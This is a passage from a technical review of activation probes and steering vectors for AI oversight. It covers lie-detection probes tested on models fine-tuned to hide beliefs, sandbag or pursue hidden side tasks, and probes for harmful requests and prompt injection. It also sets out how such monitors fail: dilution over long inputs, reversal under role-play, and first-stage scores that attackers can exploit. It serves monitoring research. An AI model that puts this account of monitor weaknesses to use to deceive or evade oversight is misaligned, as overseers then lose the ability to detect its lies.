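Transfer was best when the prompt told the model to deceive, as it had in many of the fit examples. Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes fit only on instructed lies. On Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC fell by 0.18 on lies about the model itself and by 0.49, to chance, on wrong answers in a harmful context. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fit five probes on instruction pairs. Four scored above 0.95 on a dataset where the honest and deceptive answers are again identical and only the system prompt differs. On role-play, where the answers differ, the best score was 0.706.

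In the last row of the table, where a model denies hazardous knowledge, the ranking is reversed. The reversal depends on the layer, at least in Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues fit probes on instruction pairs at two layers of that model, and the probes' AUROC on this dataset was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial as the inverse of a direct fabrication, but this doesn't necessarily follow from the evidence.

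Even the AUROC of 0.936 overstates how well the probe detects lies. At the 1% threshold, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies. Almost all of these lies are denials of knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are, so a rule that flags every denial, without using hidden states, has an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore kept only the replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, only slightly above the 97.5th percentile for random directions, 0.733.

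Al Zami and colleagues also built fit examples in which the wording of the reply did not reveal whether it was a lie. They wrote 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, and inserted the same denials after both sets. They used the difference between the two sets' means as a lie-detecting direction. On the identically worded replies, this direction scored 0.793 on Llama, about the same as the ordinary probe. On Mistral it scored 0.840, better than the ordinary probe, but on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available, it did no better than random directions. Holding the replies constant also made the questions a shortcut, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

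A probe that detects prompted lies can miss lies that come from training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model reasoned that a user was female and used feminine French word forms when translating her sentence, then told her that it did not know her gender. An instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from the threshold.

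Cooney and colleagues then prompted a model to keep the same secret about gender without training it to do so. The instruction-pair probe was still near chance, which suggests that it has trouble with this style of lie even without fine-tuning. Another probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of 0.65 across the trained models, so fine-tuning probably did make that probe worse.

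The same team rechecked an influential earlier result for instruction pairs, a reported detection rate of at least 96% for deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the detection rate was 73.2%.

### Fitting on many kinds of lie

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) varied their examples instead of following a single recipe. Their FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. They mostly used falsehoods that contradict either a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, such as a web search result, so that they would not have to work out what each model believes.

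About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing dataset. After an honest or deceptive answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply is "Yes" or "No". The probe has to judge this last reply:

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Is the last reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
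| Deceptive | No | No |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the word "Yes" nor an earlier lie alone predicts the label. The probe needs information about whether the reply matches what came before.

Another 18% of the data is mainly lies that various models wrote during deception games, under instructions or pressure, or after a long transcript of disreputable behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy text to these families so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut. They also balanced the labels and controlled for length and message count. Most of the probed models had written none of the transcripts, so the dataset was entirely off-policy for them.

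The researchers mainly tested whether probes fit on this data could catch agents pursuing a hidden side task in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated work environments. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

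Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance on the three largest models was still improving when the fit set reached its full size of about 153,000 transcripts. Goyal and colleagues used a fit set with only one kind of lie, instructed lies. As they added more of these, AUROC on instructed lies kept rising, but beyond about 560 transcripts, AUROC on other kinds of lie began to fall. By the largest fit set, it had dropped by an average of 0.015 to 0.028, depending on the layers used. Together, the two studies suggest that extra examples help more when they span many kinds of lie. This is an inference, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept all 28 families at every size and so didn't test variety separately.

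They also tested seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide beliefs or goals, along with one model of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, about 0.82 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that underperformed at maths. These results look much better than the earlier near-chance ones, but the training data was not the only change. The new probes also read several layers and compared two possible answers, and AUROC does not reflect problems with the threshold. A simpler baseline, the model's relative preference for "Yes" or "No" after the follow-up question, did as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe from the best-performing design.

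### When the text gives the answer away

Many lie datasets contain written evidence of the lie, such as an instruction to deceive or reasoning that plans it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed such evidence from tests for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, and AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38 across settings. Models trained to show the behaviour without writing about it were also harder to detect. Sandbagging probes scored 0.51 on these models, against 0.89 on the unfiltered tests, and bias probes scored 0.58, against 0.74.

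Stopping the probe from reading the tokens that contain the evidence may not be enough, because every later hidden state can carry information about them. Goyal and colleagues gave their probe the user's question and the model's reply but not the system prompt. They still suspect that the probe partly detected the instruction to lie through its effect on the reply's hidden states. To rule this out, a developer has to delete the instruction from the context and recompute the states. That can change what the model believes or intends, so the developer also needs to recheck the labels.

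Textual evidence is less of a problem when the text itself determines the label. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, fit probes on synthetic conversations to recognise those that could lead to serious harm. The probes kept a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real data. Readers can usually tell whether a conversation is high-stakes, so synthetic and real examples can share the relevant evidence. They can't recognise a false denial of knowledge in the same way. Developers should therefore check whether a person could label the use cases from the text alone. If so, synthetic examples have a good chance of transferring; otherwise, a probe's success on examples with visible evidence is little reason to expect it to work in use.

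### What to fit on

Fitting a probe on several kinds of lie usually helps when the developer does not know which kinds to expect. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes fit on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on five others. Probes fit on five of the datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth.

Adding variety to the fit data does not always help. Moustafa and colleagues fit probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best on any test set. Each fit set had 1,000 DolusChat examples, so the mixture had fewer of each kind, and they did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. When Cooney and colleagues used more varied instruction pairs, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. New wordings of the same instruction may add little if every lie still comes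 from an instruction.

Specialised probes make more sense when the threat is known. In tests on ten datasets, Natarajan and colleagues' default probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Choosing the best type of prompt for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose using the test results. In a fairer check on synthetic data, they matched each probe to a known type of deception in advance, and the matched probes beat the default in 12 of 16 cases.

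**Synthetic or natural text.** Synthetic text is acceptable for fitting a probe's weights, as the results for high-stakes conversations and FIBS show, but the probe can then raise many false alarms on other text. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a system where a lie detector selects the answers that need a careful judge, and the judges' preferences then train a reward model. Detectors fit on MASK, a dataset of lies told under pressure, kept the final policy's undetected deception close to the level achieved with a detector fit on the task's own data. However, with thresholds set to catch 90% of lies, detectors for Qwen models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers.

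A mismatch in authorship had a similar effect. When the detector was trained on other models' text but the task used the policy's own, it flagged more than half of truthful answers for an 8-billion-parameter model at high detection rates. The detector performed best when both datasets were off-policy, possibly because those answers were shorter and cleaner. Matching the two datasets therefore mattered more than using on-policy text. A developer who must fit a probe on synthetic text should at least set its threshold on natural, harmless text from the intended use, which is far easier to collect than natural lies.

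Lie-detection probes seem to work better when fit on lies the model wrote itself than on prewritten statements. Al Zami and colleagues replaced instruction pairs with 3,285 of Llama's replies, labelled by what the model believed. The average AUROC across five Liars' Bench datasets rose by 0.100, from 0.778. But system prompts had elicited those lies too, and the new examples were also more varied, so the model's authorship may not explain the whole gain.

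Probes fit on elicited lies can also detect some lies that models tell without being asked to. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested FIBS probes on false statements that Chinese models made about politically sensitive topics. Except on the smallest model, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But those models had probably learned such answers in training, and lies that a model tells to protect a goal of its own may involve different internal states. Verified examples of lies told to protect a goal are so scarce that developers should keep them for testing, and fit probes on as many other kinds of lie as they can produce.

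## Applying a probe to long inputs and long conversations

A probe fit on short prompts can fail on a long input for two unrelated reasons. First, the rule that combines per-token scores behaves differently over 900,000 tokens than over 100, even if every token's score is right. Second, earlier messages can alter the hidden states so much that a high score means the opposite of what it meant in the fit data.

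A developer can tell whether a miss came from the aggregation rule or from a change in the model's internal states by looking at the token scores on the missed passage. If those tokens still score high, the aggregation rule caused the miss. If they don't, the states have changed, and a better aggregation rule won't help.

### What length does to a mean and to a maximum

In the earlier example, each of 50 harmful tokens scored 4 and every other token scored −1. In a prompt of n tokens, the mean is

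(50 × 4 − (n − 50)) / n = 250/n − 1

The probe's score is 1.5 for a prompt of 100 tokens, 0 at 250 tokens and about −1 at 900,000. With the threshold at 0, the probe misses the request in any prompt of 250 tokens or more.

Even with a lower threshold for long prompts, the mean score is a poor way to detect the harmful request. A harmless prompt averages −1, and the harmful request raises the mean by only 250/n in a prompt of n tokens. Suppose each token's score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the mean is then 1/√n, so the request raises the mean by 250/√n standard deviations, which is 25 at 100 tokens but 0.26 at 900,000. The AUROC at 900,000 tokens is about 0.57. Real prompts would be harder to classify, because their average score also varies with topic and style, and that variation doesn't shrink as prompts get longer.

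Taking the maximum removes the dilution, since the harmful tokens score 4 however much text surrounds them. But every harmless token can now cause a false alarm on its own. If a share p of harmless tokens exceeds the threshold and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that chance is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

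Keeping false alarms to 1% of harmless 900,000-token prompts requires a per-token false-alarm rate, p, of about one in 90 million. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold only has to rise from 4.75 to 5.59 standard deviations above the mean, but measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of millions of harmless tokens. Tokens also aren't independent. A security tutorial that triggers the probe on one token will probably trigger it on many, so at a given p, false alarms fall on fewer prompts than the formula predicts.

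A compromise is to average over a short window and take the highest window average, which McKenzie and colleagues call "max of rolling means". A ten-token window inside the harmful request averages 4 at any prompt length, while a lone harmless token would have to score above 9 to bring its window's average above 0. This rule can miss a very short harmful passage, since two tokens at 4 and eight at −1 average exactly 0.

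Cunningham and colleagues use a moving average instead. Each token's running score is half its own score plus half the previous running score, and the probe reports the highest running score. About 97% of the weight falls on the latest five tokens, so this rule is close to a plain maximum. In their tests for bioweapons requests, a probe that took the mean did worse than the smallest language model trained as a classifier. The moving-average probe, trained the same way, did better than a classifier more than three times that size.

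### The Gemini experiments

Kramár and colleagues tried these rules on inputs near the maximum length that Gemini accepts. They fit the probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short requests for help with cyberattacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They chose the thresholds using other short prompts. They made the long test inputs by surrounding a harmful or harmless request with code from public repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

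| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after fitting | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
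| Attention probe, fit on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a detection prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, given the same prompt | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. It passes each hidden state through a small neural network to get a vector y, then computes a weight exp(q · y) and a value u · y, where q and u are learned. Its score is the weighted average of the values. (The probes here have several such pairs, called heads, and add up the results.)

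The weighting delays dilution but doesn't prevent it, because every other token in the input still gets some weight. In the example above, suppose each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The average then reaches zero at about 200,000 tokens instead of at 250, and at 900,000 it is −0.74. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe overtriggers on long inputs, but their results show no false alarms and a great many misses.

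Switching the attention probe to a maximum produced the opposite failure. It caught every long attack and flagged 43.97% of harmless long inputs. The rolling-window probe limits the competition to ten neighbouring tokens. For the window ending at token t, with weights a and values z, it computes

z̄ₜ = Σ aⱼzⱼ / Σ aⱼ, summed over j = t − 9, …, t

and its score is the largest z̄ₜ in the input. A harmful token therefore competes with nine others at most, and a single odd token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum.

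The results are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the test probably contained 231 attacks, and 3.03% against 1.73% would mean seven misses against four. Scores also varied with the random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data. When they resampled those runs, the rolling-window probe beat the linear and attention baselines more than 99% of the time, but it beat a probe designed by an automated program search 51% of the time. The experiments support using some form of local maximum but don't show which form is best.

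These results also show that the failure came from averaging, which diluted the signal from the harmful tokens. The rolling-window probe caught 97% of long attacks with few false alarms, using a threshold set on short prompts, so those tokens must still have scored high among 900,000 others. But the surrounding text was code, which is unlikely to change how a model interprets the request, so this test doesn't cover conversations that change what a score means.

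Evidence from shorter texts also supports using the maximum. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on long answers, and the maximum beat the mean for all three models at both length limits, 256 and 1,024 tokens. The gap grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points at the longer limit on Mistral-Nemo, but stayed at about one point on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Changing the rule after fitting can also lower accuracy on ordinary texts. Sadeghi and Becker fit directions on the last token of each text, then scored every token and kept the maximum. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. A direction that works on the last token, where the model has read the whole text, may not work on tokens in the middle. Using the same rule for fitting and scoring does not guarantee accuracy either. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes used a maximum for both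 and still flagged 82.14% of harmless long inputs.

### Fitting on long inputs, or deferring to a language model

Fitting the attention probe on long inputs also solved the length problem. This probe scored 2.38% on Kramár and colleagues' weighted error measure, against 2.64% for the rolling-window probe fit only on short inputs. But fitting it took 22 times the resources, because the training program has to keep swapping hidden states in and out of the chips' memory.

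The extra compute for long inputs may well be worthwhile for a team that needs one final probe, but it matters more during development. The automated search alone evaluated about 2,500 probe designs, and running it on long inputs would have taken far more compute.

Another option is to let the probe handle the clear cases and send the rest to a language model. The system passes inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and asks the language model about those in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, Kramár and colleagues deferred about 8% of inputs and got a lower error than either the probe or Flash achieved alone. They also report beating Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring far fewer inputs. However, the error bars are wide and overlap, and they drew the cost curves from test data, so the best point on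 a curve would probably be somewhat worse on new data.

Deferral catches the probe's errors only when their scores fall in the uncertain range. The mean probe in the example gives the 900,000-token attack almost exactly the score of a harmless prompt, so the system would pass the attack without running the language model on it. The aggregation rule therefore has to be corrected before deferral can help. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that attackers may only need to find inputs that the first stage scores as clearly harmless, since the stronger model is never run on those.

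The language model may also do worse on long inputs. Flash missed a slightly smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe. The unsafe inputs contained unsafe passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. The guardrails caught 76.04% of these inputs when they were about 250 words long and 25.10% when they were about 32,000 words long.

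To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell only from 85.41% to 67.50%, so most of the original drop came from dilution. Dilution affects these models even though they were not set up to average over the input. Their attention to the unsafe passage shrank by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew.

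Chen and colleagues' simplest remedy is to split the input into chunks and check each one separately. Together with settings chosen by input length, this improved the average result of six guardrails by 22%. But as with taking a maximum, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of chunks. A 900,000-token input makes 900 chunks of 1,000 tokens, and if each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is again 59%.

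### Conversations with many turns

The remedies for length did not work well on multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several messages. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of them, and the attention probe fit on long inputs missed 29.34%. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.41%, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The fit set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may explain much of this.

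A probe can also respond to how far a conversation has progressed. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. In the usual test, the positive cases are moments just after the agent has read an injection and the negative cases are other moments in the same runs, so the two groups also differ in how far the run has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length, without hidden states, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

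Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack. Adding such cases to the fit data as negative examples cut the first rate to 17% and the second to 11%, while changing only the classifier left them at 59% and 95%. Each probe read a single token, so no rule for aggregating scores across tokens could have lowered these rates.

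The improved probe kept only part of its advantage in applications that were not in its training data. It still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probe caught 95%. Part of this loss came from the threshold, because the improved probe's scores were lower overall in these applications.

### When a conversation reverses a probe

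In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a single direction through a conversation. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave Gemma 3 27B each question with both possible answers. They recorded the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" and fit a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was factual. Because they supplied the answers, they could see how the probe scored a false answer the model would not have given.

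They summarise the result as a margin. With φ for the probe's score,

margin = Σ ( φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer) )

summed over all questions. If true answers score 2 and false ones −2, each question contributes 4. If the scores swap, each contributes −4. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the margin measures ranking and ignores the threshold.

In a warm-up test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with reversed answers followed. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A similar direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. The model's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the instruction required. One explanation is that the probe had always measured which answer the model should give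 rather than which answer is true, and these are the same in ordinary prompts.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added examples with an opposite-day instruction to the fit set, so that the fitted direction would have to classify facts correctly with or without the instruction. They applied this probe to two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin on general facts stayed roughly steady in both, but the margin on questions related to the conversation's topic reversed.

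The model's behaviour changed in the same way. After the chakras conversation, it still answered 95% of general questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%. A monitor that used this probe to catch false statements would have passed a routine check with general facts but failed on chakras, the topic on which the model was making false statements.

Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

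- **Who wrote the conversation.** Another model or an earlier study had supplied the original transcripts, and Gemma only read them as its own past messages. When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed in a similar way.
- **Switching sides.** In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.
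- **Correction.** After the chakras conversation, they added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras recovered partly but stayed negative.
- **Stories.** When the model had instead written a science-fiction story at the user's request, the margin changed much less, even if the story was about a language model that becomes conscious.
- **Model size.** The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal and the 4-billion-parameter one almost none. A clean result on a small model is therefore little reassurance about a larger one.

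The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fit another direction, at the token before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "Yes". With no prior conversation, adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, it pushed answers about chakras towards "No". Its effect stayed about the same throughout the consciousness conversation, so a vector that passes a test in one long conversation may still fail in another.

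### Roles, instructions and what the probe measured

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play, meaning that the model's states reorganise to fit its role in the conversation. The swings during the argument support this reading, because a lasting change in what the model represents as true should not reverse each time the speaker changes. The weak effect of stories also fits, since a model writing fiction for a user is still in the assistant role.

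The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so they tested few conversations and few concepts. They read the states after the answer, which leaves open whether those states influence what the model says. The steering test doesn't settle this because it used a different token and a different direction, and the mechanism remains unknown. Asking the question may also change the role. They couldn't repeat the longer tests on Qwen3 14B, which answered the consciousness questions with about chance accuracy even without a conversation.

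Short inputs can also cause this kind of failure. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) changed probe readings with a one-sentence instruction to respond as an American liberal Democrat or conservative Republican. They had fit probes for truth and morality in Llama 3.1 8B on uncontroversial statements, with no persona. On ordinary statements, the probes mostly stayed accurate under both personas. On controversial actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% across three types of probe under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one. These questions have no agreed answers, so the shifts aren't errors in the way the chakras results are. But in both cases, the readings stay stable on general items and shift on items related to the context.

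A probe for truth can reverse even though the model still encodes the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are identical with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe fit only on ally trials could be tracking either, like x₁ and x₂ in the two-feature example. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it deceived rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fit on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while a probe fit on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000.

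This suggests fitting probes on contexts where the true answer differs from the expected one. Adding opposite-day examples did this and made the probe sturdier, but it still reversed in other conversations. Jayabahu's probe had the advantage of being tested on the game it was fit on, and it may have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt. On a harder version, where the model had to infer the bit, a direction carried over from the original game scored as low as 0.282. Fitting on a mix of contexts seems to make a probe more reliable in those contexts, but doesn't guarantee that it will work in others. It also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have.

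Refitting a probe for each prompt or turn can exaggerate the differences between them. In Jayabahu's work, probes refit for each of 14 versions of the system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fit once and applied to all 14, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, so much of the apparent effect of the prompt came from refitting. Lampinen and colleagues kept their direction fixed during each conversation, so refitting can't explain their reversals. It could explain part of the result in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), which fit a separate classifier for agreement at each turn of a discussion and found that the direction drifted steadily, with neighbouring turns the most alike. Such an orderly drift is unlikely to result from chance alone, but the paper's remedy, fitting one direction on all turns together, is sensible whether or not refitting contributed.

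### Why better aggregation does not fix a reversal

A maximum, a rolling window and a moving average all select from or combine scores that the probe has already computed, so they can't correct scores that have reversed. Suppose false statements used to score 4 and true ones −4, and a conversation swaps them. The maximum now flags true statements. A rolling window makes the same error more consistently, because averaging reduces noise. No choice of threshold fixes this, as in the reversed two-feature example.

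Deferral helps only when the swapped scores land between the two thresholds. A false statement that scores −4 passes without being deferred. To catch such cases, an operator can send the language model a random sample of long conversations, regardless of their scores, and look for disagreements with the probe.

Fitting a probe on long inputs helps prevent a reversal only if those inputs contain the kind of content that causes it. A probe fit on requests surrounded by a million tokens of code learns to ignore code. Preparing a probe for role changes requires conversations in which the model takes different positions, with true and false statements at several turns. Testing requires such conversations too, with questions about each conversation's own topic.

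Chunking is a partial exception if the developer reruns the model on each chunk. This removes the influence of the earlier conversation, which would remain in a window of the existing hidden states. The sturdier probe ranked true answers above false ones when no conversation preceded them, so scoring a claim in a fresh context might restore that ranking. Chen and colleagues tested chunking only against dilution, so this use is speculative. It requires an extra run of the model, and it fails for statements such as "I did what you asked", which can't be judged without the conversation. It would also miss attacks that look harmless one message at a time.

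## Choosing where to extract a steering vector and where to add it

Building a steering vector requires choosing which token's hidden state to record, whether to average over several tokens, and how to format the example answers. Whoever uses the vector then has to choose which tokens to add it at. The last section described a vector whose effect reversed during a conversation. A poor choice of position or format can cause a similar failure on a single short prompt, and the multiple-choice tests that developers often use may not reveal it.

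### Just before the answer, or earlier

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests how much the choice of extraction token matters. Its main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Each prompt describes a scenario, asks how to classify the behaviour, lists the options A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected), and ends with "Answer:". The researchers build difference-of-means vectors between labels, for example from taboo scenarios to matching expected ones.

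At "Answer:", the two groups differ in whether the behaviour is acceptable and in whether the model is about to write A or C. A vector extracted from the hidden states there could capture either difference. At the end of the scenario, the model has not yet read the options, so a vector extracted at that point can't contain the letters.

The researchers tested whether each vector captured the concept or the answer letters by keeping the vector fixed and changing what each letter meant. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that captured the concept should raise A relative to B, while one that captured the letters should still raise C relative to A.

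They tried all five alternative codes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how much each vector changed the gap in probability between two options. The vector extracted at the "Answer:" token moved the gap between the original letters by 0.218. A vector extracted at the end of the scenario and added at the same "Answer:" token moved it by 0.004, which is 98.3% less. The two vectors also pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.028 and 0.178.

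Differences in vector length do not explain the loss, because the end-of-scenario vector moved the original letters by only 0.009 even after the researchers rescaled it to the length of the other vector. A mismatch between where the vector was extracted and where it was added does not explain the loss either, because adding it at the end of the scenario, where it was extracted, had almost no effect on the letters.

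However, extracting the vector earlier is not a remedy, because it also reduced the shift towards the intended label, from an already small 0.017 to 0.007. The end-of-scenario vector had little effect on the letters mainly because it had little effect overall. It might influence the concept more if added at the end of the scenario, but when the researchers tested this, they reported only the effect on the letters.

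### Does the vector carry the concept or the letter?

The detailed results for the vector from "Answer:" give a rough answer. The table averages over the four models and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected). The effects are changes in the log odds between two options, so an effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended label |
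|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Average | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Over all six codes, each letter stands for the label the vector should raise as often as for the label it should lower. Any push on the letters therefore cancels out of the last column's average, and the remaining 1.0 estimates the concept's own contribution. By the same argument, 3.6 estimates the contribution of the letters. The two add up to 4.6, almost exactly the effect under the original code, so treating them as separate and additive fits the data well. (Leaving out the original code spoils the cancellation and lowers the average for the concept, so the 0.017 above is an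 underestimate.)

On this estimate, the vector carries both the concept and the letter effect, but the concept accounts for only about a fifth of the gain a developer would see when testing with the original code. The researchers also used gradients to find the directions that most affect the choice between letters. The part of the vector along those directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of its letter effect.

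The balance between concept and letter varied with the model and the layer. In a test that also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, Qwen2.5-7B followed the concept more than the letter, while the other three models did the reverse. Vectors from halfway through the models slightly favoured the concept, and those from three quarters of the way through favoured the letter. On a different dataset, of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the concept outweighed the letter under all five alternative codes. This may be partly because that test used earlier layers for three of the four models.

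Averaging over codes also gives a vector that works better when models answer in words. The researchers extracted a vector under each of the six codes, averaged them and rescaled the average to the original length. The gain under the original code fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", it rose from 2.85 to 3.91. A developer who had tested only with the original letters would have kept the vector extracted under a single code.

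The problem therefore comes from tying each label to one letter during extraction, not from using multiple-choice questions. Panickssery and colleagues' recipe can avoid it by balancing the letters across labels. When the NormBank researchers swapped the letters on the published hallucination and refusal vectors, the vectors kept 94% to 110% of their effect.

### Averaging over a whole response

A developer can avoid answer letters by extracting the steering vector from free text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) used 50 scenarios, written by the researchers, in which an AI assistant has made a mistake and a user asks about it. A model answered each one under two system prompts that were identical except for a final instruction, which was either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers averaged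 the hidden states over all the tokens of each response, fit a logistic regression to separate honest from dishonest responses, and used its weights as the steering direction.

Averaging over a response removes much of the variation specific to individual words, but steering acts on individual tokens, which vary far more than the averages do. Suppose honest and dishonest responses average +1 and −1 along the steering direction, and the response averages within each class have a standard deviation of 0.2. If each response average covers 100 independent tokens, individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 0 then separates the response averages almost perfectly but puts 31% of tokens on the wrong side.

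This matters for Herbster and colleagues because two of their three methods use such a threshold to decide which tokens to steer. They therefore plotted single tokens as well as averages along the direction, and found the two classes still well separated. This check needs no new data, since the developer has already computed each token's state.

On Llama-3.3-70B, with a system prompt that called for dishonesty, all three methods raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100 at the best layers, as scored by another model. The examples used for fitting came from instructions to deceive, which earlier made lie detectors hard to interpret. But the same direction also restored some honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, so it captured more than the wording of the instruction.

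### When the prompt or the answer format changes

Steering vectors can be fragile. Tan and colleagues, cited by Braun, found in 2024 that the vectors generalised poorly when prompts changed and that some behaviours could not be steered at all.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested a larger change. They built vectors for Llama 3 models from multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, and the vectors worked on held-out questions from the same dataset. They then wrote 540 questions meant to resemble real use, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis, and had Llama 3 70B grade the answers. The vectors made no obvious difference, but the scores were averaged over nine behaviours, so success on one or two could have gone unnoticed.

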